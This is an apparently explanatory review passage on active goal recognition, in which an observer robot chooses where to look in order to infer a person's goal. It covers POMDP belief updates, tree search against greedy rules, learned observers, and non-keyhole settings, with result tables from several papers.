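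A POMDP describes an agent that must act without seeing the whole state of the world. It has these parts:

- a set of states, with a probability that the process starts in each
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward for each action in each state
- a set of observations, with the probability of receiving each one after an action leads to a given state
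- a horizon, the number of steps before the process ends.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent keeps a belief about the state and updates it after every action and observation. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so the agent doesn't have to store the history. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Many models multiply rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

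In active goal recognition, the observer is the agent choosing actions, and the actor is part of a world the observer can't fully see. The hidden state of that world includes the actor's goal. The observer can therefore treat driving to a cupboard and looking inside like any other action. The value of looking depends on how much a better belief helps the observer act.

### An observer with its own work to do

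Amato and Baisero's *Active Goal Recognition* (2019), which shares its title with Shvo and McIlraith's paper, models an observer that has another job. They criticise earlier methods for assuming that the observer gives nothing up by watching and has no task other than recognition. In their example, a robot has to clean a bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen, and open the right door for a person who is about to leave. If it watched the person the whole time, it would know which door to open but would not clean the bathroom.

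A state in the POMDP combines the observer's state, the actor's state and the actor's goal. The observer can work, look at the actor, or commit to a decision about the goal, for instance by opening a door. Looking always reveals the actor's exact position.

They tested the model in two small domains. In the first, the actor walks along a corridor with 21 positions, each with a door, and waits at the door it wants until the observer opens it by remote control. The observer receives a reward of 10 for each step of its own work, 0 for idling and -2 for looking. It receives 100 for opening the right door once the actor is there, and -100 for any other attempt to open a door. Since the observer can't work while it looks, each look leaves it 12 worse off than a step of work. Opening a door has a higher expected immediate reward than another step of work only if the observer is more than 55 percent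 sure that the actor is waiting there.

In the second domain, the observer and actor share a room with walls. The actor visits four stations and waits for help at the last one, which is its goal. The observer earns 5 per step at its own workstation, loses 1 for each move, and earns 100 for helping at the right station at the right time. It sees the actor only when nothing blocks the view, and it has no separate action for looking.

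Amato and Baisero computed policies with SARSOP, a POMDP solver that plans before the observer starts. They also solved three other versions for comparison. In the first, the observer always sees the actor without losing reward. In the second, a huge penalty stops the observer from deciding on a goal, and in the third, the same penalty stops it from working. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 simulated episodes.

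| Observer | Corridor | Shared room |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the actor for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Chooses when to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only recognizes the goal | 68.1 | 53.3 |

The observer that chose when to look did nearly as well as the one that saw everything. In the corridor, it worked for the first few steps, because an early look would reveal little about where the actor would stop. It then looked once, opened the door if the actor was waiting, and otherwise went back to work before checking again. In the shared room, it worked until the actor was probably nearing its last station, then went to find the actor. It helped at steps 13 to 16, compared with steps 12 to 14 for the observer that saw everything. Looking was most useful shortly before the observer could act on the answer, even though an earlier look could have told it something.

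This behaviour depends on rewards that Amato and Baisero set by hand, a practice Zhang and colleagues criticise in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*. If opening the right door earned 10 instead of 100, it would earn no more than a step of work, and the observer would never look. Amato and Baisero suggest using the comparison versions to detect this kind of imbalance. For example, if an observer's total reward is close to that of an observer that only works, the designer may have made recognition worth too little.

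SARSOP also couldn't solve versions with more than about 6,000 states, and the shared room already had 6,084. The small kitchen's 8,192 states and three goals make 24,576 combinations, before counting the observer's own position, though many can't occur. Amato and Baisero expected solvers that plan only the next action, while the observer is at work, to handle much larger problems, and thought simple greedy rules might be enough.

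### One belief for the actor's state and goal

Zhang and colleagues tried both suggestions in 2025. Their observer has no other task, so its reward can depend directly on how well it knows the goal. They also drop the separate category of looking actions. Any action that changes the observer's position or direction may change what it sees next.

The observer knows the candidate goals and how the actor's actions change the world, but not where the actor starts or how it chooses its actions. It keeps a joint belief *j*(*s*, *g*), the probability that the actor is in state *s* and has goal *g*. It updates this belief in two steps.

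**Predict.** The observer works out where the actor may have moved. It uses a model π̂ of how an actor with each goal chooses its actions:

P(s′ | s, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · π̂(a | s, g), summed over the actor's actions *a*.

The predicted belief is then

j⁻(s′, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, g) · j(s, g), summed over the earlier states *s*.

**Correct.** The observer receives an observation *o* from its own position *u* and applies Bayes' rule:

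j(s′, g) = P(o | s′, u) · j⁻(s′, g) / P(o).

P(o) is the sum of the numerator over every state and goal. The observer gets the probability of a goal by summing the joint belief over all states.

Suppose the kitchen observer has just seen fill-kettle, which gave tea and coffee probabilities of 0.42 each and noodles 0.16 under the 2010 formula. The actor then takes a few steps that the observer doesn't see. After those steps, the tea tin is open with probability 0.8 if the actor is making tea, and closed if the actor is making anything else. No other part of the state matters here.

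| Goal and tin | After predicting | If the tin is closed | If the tin is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, open | 0.34 | 0 | 1 |
| Tea, closed | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Coffee, closed | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Noodles, closed | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0 |

The prediction splits tea's 0.42 between two states but doesn't change the total for any goal. Only the correction does that. If the observer finds the tin closed, it eliminates the state where tea is the goal and the tin is open, and the remaining probabilities rise in proportion. Coffee becomes the most likely goal even though the observer has seen nothing to do with coffee. (The figures come from the unrounded starting probabilities.)

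Shvo and McIlraith's planner treated a fact as settled once the observer had sensed it. Here, the actor may open the tin after the observer has looked, so the next prediction includes that possibility. Suppose an actor who wants tea and hasn't yet opened the tin has an even chance of opening it in the next step. If the observer looks again and the tin is still closed, the probability that the actor wants tea falls from 0.13 to 0.07.

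The position *u* determines how much the observer learns from not seeing something. An observer facing the wall will see no open tin whether or not there is one, so P(o | s′, u) is the same for every state and the belief doesn't change. An unreliable sensor still changes the belief, but less than a reliable one would. If the observer fails to notice an open tin one time in four, a report that the tin is closed leaves the probability of tea at 0.23 instead of 0.13.

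### What a look is worth

The observer would like to maximize the probability it gives to the true goal, but it can't calculate this without knowing which goal that is. Zhang and colleagues therefore average over its current belief. With probability *b*(*g*) the true goal is *g*, in which case the observer's confidence in the true goal is also *b*(*g*), so the expected confidence is

R = Σ b(g)², summed over the goals.

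With three goals, R ranges from 1/3 when they are equally likely to 1 when the observer is certain. Before looking in the kitchen, it is 0.42² + 0.42² + 0.16², or about 0.38. If the observer looks at the tin, there are two possible results:

| Result | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.34 | 1 |
| Closed | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The expected reward is about 0.65. Looking at something that reveals nothing about the goal, such as a kettle that is full in either case, leaves the expected reward at 0.38.

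The same calculation can compare two informative checks. If an actor making noodles would have taken the packet by now with probability 0.8, checking for the packet has an expected reward of 0.53. The landmark method gave no basis for preferring the tin, since teabag-in and noodles-in are each a landmark for only one goal. The probabilistic observer prefers to check the tin because noodles are less likely to be the goal, so the packet will probably still be there.

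If the observer's model of the actor is correct, 0.65 is also the expected probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after looking. If the model is wrong, the observer can earn a high reward by becoming confident in the wrong goal, as it could with Bisson's entropy measure.

### Searching through future observations

If the cupboard is three moves away, none of the robot's possible next actions would reveal anything, so a robot that compared only immediate rewards would have no reason to set off. Zhang and colleagues instead add up the rewards over future steps, discounting later ones. To do this exactly, the robot would have to consider every sequence of its own actions and every observation that might follow each action, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

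They use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some of these futures instead. The root of the tree is the current belief and the observer's position. The program repeats these steps:

1. It moves down the tree, choosing observer actions that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried.
2. After each action, it predicts the actor's movement, samples a goal and a state from the belief, and works out what the observer would see.
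3. It updates the belief as if that observation had really arrived. If this leads to a new point in the tree, it uses the immediate reward there as a first estimate of its value.
4. It passes the result back up the tree, averaging it with earlier results.

In the experiments, the program did this 100 times before each action. The observer then took the first action that looked best, received a real observation and began a new search.

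Zhang and colleagues call the method domain-independent in the sense that it doesn't need a hand-written rule about where to go. It still requires a model of the actor, the environment and what the observer can see from each position.

### Six settings on a grid

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues had an actor cross a grid with obstacles to reach one of three candidate goals. The observer could see a 5-by-5 area in front of it, except where an obstacle blocked its view. Both could move forward, turn left or right, or stay still, and the observer could also pass through obstacles. The actor took the route with the lowest total penalty on a private map, so its route could look wasteful to the observer. The observer assumed that the actor usually took the best action and occasionally a random one.

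There were two grid sizes, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20. The observer started facing the actor from a distance of 3, 5 or 7 cells on the small grid and 3, 5 or 10 on the large one. Each of the six settings had ten layouts with five tasks each, or 50 tasks in all. Zhang and colleagues compared four observers:

- **Random movement** used a passive recognition method and moved at random.
- **Search-and-follow** used the same passive method but looked for the actor and then followed it.
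- **Greedy** kept a joint belief and moved towards the actor's most likely position.
- **Tree search** kept a joint belief and planned its movements as described above, with an extra term in the reward for uncertainty about the actor's state.

An observer succeeded if it gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 when the actor arrived.

| Grid and starting distance | Random | Search-and-follow | Greedy | Tree search |
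|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 cells | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Small, 5 cells | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Small, 7 cells | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Large, 3 cells | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Large, 5 cells | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Large, 10 cells | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The random observer scores below the one in three that guessing would achieve because of the threshold. An observer that never sees the actor still assigns each goal a probability of 1/3, which always counts as a failure. On the large grid with the longest starting distance, the random observer gave the true goal an average final probability of 0.40.

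Each setting had 50 tasks, so tree search's three-task lead over the greedy rule on the large grid at 3 cells could easily be chance. At 10 cells, the greedy rule succeeded in 30 tasks and tree search in 15. Tree search also had higher convergence than the greedy rule at 3 cells on the large grid (0.51 against 0.45) and lower convergence at 10 cells (0.12 against 0.22).

### Separating better movement from better inference

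The success rates alone don't measure how much each observer gained from where it moved, because the greedy observer and search-and-follow differ both in how they move and in how they interpret what they see.

The first two observers used the same passive method, so the difference between their results shows what purposeful movement added. It raised the success rate from 0.24 to 0.66 in the easiest small setting, but only from 0.12 to 0.16 in the hardest large one, where the actor was difficult to find. Both observers moved, one of them at random, so the experiment doesn't measure the advantage of moving over staying still.

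Zhang and colleagues recorded the observations that each of the four observers collected and gave the same sequences to both recognition methods, so that any difference in the results would come from inference and not from the observer's movement. The joint belief had higher convergence in all six settings, whichever observer had collected the observations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to how the methods treat steps on which the observer doesn't see the actor. Their passive method adapts Masters and Sardina's approach for navigation. Each time the observer sees the actor again, the method calculates how many more steps the actor has taken since the last sighting than an efficient route to each goal would need, and adds this to that goal's cost difference. It doesn't update the probabilities between sightings or before the first one. The joint belief rules out positions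 the observer could see were empty, and so lowers the probability of goals that would have brought the actor there. If an observer watches the only short route to one goal for ten steps and nobody appears, the passive method's probabilities stay the same, while the joint belief shifts towards the other goals.

This may not be the whole explanation, because the two methods also model the actor differently. One relies on cost differences, and the other predicts each step. Testing a joint belief that was updated only when the actor was seen would have separated the two effects. Zhang and colleagues say that a passive method could also account for missing sightings, but that modelling them explicitly would make its computation grow exponentially.

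A stationary observer can use this kind of evidence. With a fixed camera facing the cupboard, it could maintain the same joint belief and lower the probability of tea each time the camera showed the tin still closed. An observer that can move can also choose positions from which not seeing the actor would be informative.

### Why the greedy rule won

Tree search performed worse than a greedy rule that does no planning, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search didn't look far enough ahead. It looked an average of eight steps ahead on the small grid but only four on the large one. The observer learns little until it sees the actor. When the actor starts 10 cells away and the observer can see about five, few of the possible four-step futures include a sighting, so the search rates most first moves about equally. The greedy rule moves the observer toward the actor's most likely position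 without predicting what it will see there.

The results in the other settings fit this explanation. On the small grid at 7 cells, where tree search usually reached far enough to include a sighting, the search succeeded in only one task fewer than the greedy rule. Zhang and colleagues also gave tree search the greedy rule's reward, which increases as the observer approaches the actor's most likely position. The search still did worse than the greedy rule, so the squared reward can't be the only cause. They suggest that a better solver would discard unpromising branches and search the rest more deeply.

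The greedy rule works on the grid because an observer that gets close to the actor can usually see where it is going. In the kitchen, the actor's most likely position after fill-kettle may well be beside the kettle. The greedy robot would drive there and learn nothing about whether the actor is making tea or coffee, while a search that reached the cupboard would send the robot to check the tin. The same problem arises in Zhang and colleagues' example with the monitor. A second test domain, in which the informative place was away from the actor, would have better tested what planning adds.

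### Learned actors and a learned observer

The 2025 system assumes that all actors with the same goal choose their actions in the same way. *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who both want coffee, one of whom goes straight to the machine while the other checks email first. The paper adds a hidden type τ that stays fixed while the actor pursues its goal. The joint belief becomes *j*(*s*, *g*, τ), and the prediction step uses a separate model of behaviour for each type.

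In the kitchen, some people making tea might fetch the teabag first, while others might heat the water first. If those who fetch the teabag first would certainly have opened the tin by now, a closed tin rules them out. If the person is making tea, they must then be heating the water first, so the observer should expect the tin to stay closed a little longer.

The 2026 system also replaces two hand-written parts with learned ones. It predicts the actor's next action with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained the model on recorded routes labelled with the actor's goal and type. Because the model is slow and sometimes wrong, the observer runs it only when the actor is in view, and uses its prediction only when the model's confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the observer uses a simple prediction based on distance.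 It still updates its belief with explicit formulas.

The second learned part is the observer's policy. It takes an image of the current belief about the actor's position and goal as input, and learns by trial and error, with rewards for keeping the actor in view and reducing the entropy of the belief about the goal. The policy is trained beforehand, so the observer doesn't have to search before every move.

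The test set contained 1,535 tasks with four types of actor. The table gives convergence as a percentage. Each cell has three figures, for starting distances of 3, 5 and 7.

| Grid | Hand-written parts | Vision-language model, always trusted | Vision-language model, only when confident | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 38, 29, 24 | 28, 25, 20 | 37, 31, 23 | 38, 30, 20 |
| 12 × 12 | 37, 33, 25 | 31, 32, 24 | 40, 33, 25 | 33, 37, 27 |
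| 15 × 15 | 37, 27, 19 | 33, 26, 18 | 39, 26, 19 | 38, 30, 23 |

When the observer always trusted the vision-language model, its convergence was lower in all nine settings. A wrong prediction can cause lasting errors because every later belief builds on it. With the confidence threshold, convergence averaged 30.3 over the nine settings, close to the hand-written system's 29.9. The learned policy averaged 30.7. It did best on the two larger grids at distances of 5 and 7, where the observer had to find an actor it couldn't see well at first, but it did worse than the hand-written system in the hardest setting on the smallest grid.

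The learned parts matched the hand-written ones without clearly improving on them. This may still be useful where nobody can write down a reliable model of the actor, but the grid doesn't test that case well, because a planner with hidden cost maps generated the simulated actors. The reward for keeping the actor in view also builds in the greedy rule's assumption that the best place to learn about the actor is near it.

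Both systems describe how an observer could act rather than how people do act. *Human active goal recognition*, a Monash University student project supervised by two of the researchers, proposes to compare the 2025 model with the choices and beliefs of people doing similar tasks.

### When the actor notices

The 2025 and 2026 systems both assume keyhole recognition, because their prediction step uses P(s′ | s, g), which depends on the actor's state and goal but not on the observer's position. Zhang and colleagues say this is reasonable for a drone high above the people it monitors, but the assumption is harder to defend for a robot in a small kitchen.

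Suppose people politely stay away from the cupboard while the robot is there. Someone making tea would then leave the tin closed for as long as the robot kept checking it. The closed tin would be no evidence against tea, but the robot would lower the probability of tea after every look and become more confident about coffee because of its own presence. To avoid this, the prediction step would need a model of how the actor responds to the observer, P(s′ | s, g, u).

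*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that tests whether another driver is paying attention by edging towards the driver's lane. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid the car, while a distracted one carries on. The car's reward favours movements that are expected to reduce the entropy of its belief, and discourages collisions. In simulation, its belief was more accurate than a passive car's in all three traffic situations, and the passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. The active car also did better in a study with human drivers, some of whom were distracted by phones.

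This method works only if drivers react when the car nudges towards them, which the keyhole assumption rules out. It therefore requires a more demanding model of how each kind of driver responds, learned from recorded driving. For simplicity, it also assumes that the driver knows the car's next few movements. Sadigh and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out how willing people are to be probed in this way.

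An actor may also react in order to mislead. In *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and How (2019) consider a guard at a checkpoint who doesn't know whether an approaching person is harmless or hostile. The guard can signal by hand, use a loudspeaker or set off a flare, and the person either stops or keeps coming. A hostile person balances getting closer against behaving as a harmless person would. Shen and How train the guard against hostile people who vary in how rational and deceptive they are. They reward the guard for reducing its uncertainty and for staying unpredictable, so an opponent can't easily learn how to exploit it. Against an opponent that adapted to the guard, this approach performed better than a standard POMDP method designed to be robust.

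In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the observer offers payments for certain actions in certain places, chosen so that different types of actor respond differently. Five types of actor crossed a 10-by-10 grid monitored by fixed sensors. They differed in what they wanted and in how reliably they moved. The observer identified the right type 28.7 percent of the time without payments and 57.1 percent with them, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The payments are the same for everyone, so the observer doesn't need to know the type in advance. But it sets them before the actor starts and then only watches, which makes the method closer to goal recognition design than to methods in which the observer moves. The observer also needs to know how each type would respond to a payment.

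In *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026) drop the keyhole assumption and consider an actor that welcomes help. A helper watches the actor move through rooms with locked doors, infers where it is going, and opens doors on the way. In their example, the actor would need 17 steps alone. After watching the actor's first few moves, the helper gives the correct goal a probability of about 0.8, fetches the blue key and opens the blue door. The actor sees the open door, changes its plan and arrives in 11 steps.

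The helper has to account for how its own action changed the actor's plan. Whenever a door opens or somebody picks up a key, it restarts recognition with its latest probabilities as the new prior. This avoids judging the actor's new route against a plan that no longer makes sense. Unlike the kitchen robot, the helper can always see the whole environment. Only the actor's goal and way of choosing actions are hidden, so the helper never has to decide where to look.

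### Goals that change or aren't on the list

The joint belief also assumes that the actor keeps the same goal. Once the kitchen observer sees an open tea tin, it gives coffee a probability of 0, and no later observation can raise that probability, even if the actor notices that the teabags are stale and decides on coffee instead. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that has to notice such changes while cooking with a person, in a setup with up to 30 recipes. The robot tracks several possible sequences of past actions, checks how plausible they are and gives less weight to actions that may belong to an abandoned goal. It also actively tries to find out what the person wants. In tests with three kinds of simulated human behaviour, it did better than repeated Bayesian updating.

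The candidate goals are fixed as well, so however many cupboards the robot checks, it still can't recognize that the actor is filling a hot-water bottle. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents BALI, which combines what a person says with what the person does, so that a cooking robot can work without a complete list of goals. BALI can also ask questions, and weighs its uncertainty about the goal against the disruption of interrupting the person. In cooking tasks with open-ended goals, it did better than methods that used only language or only actions.
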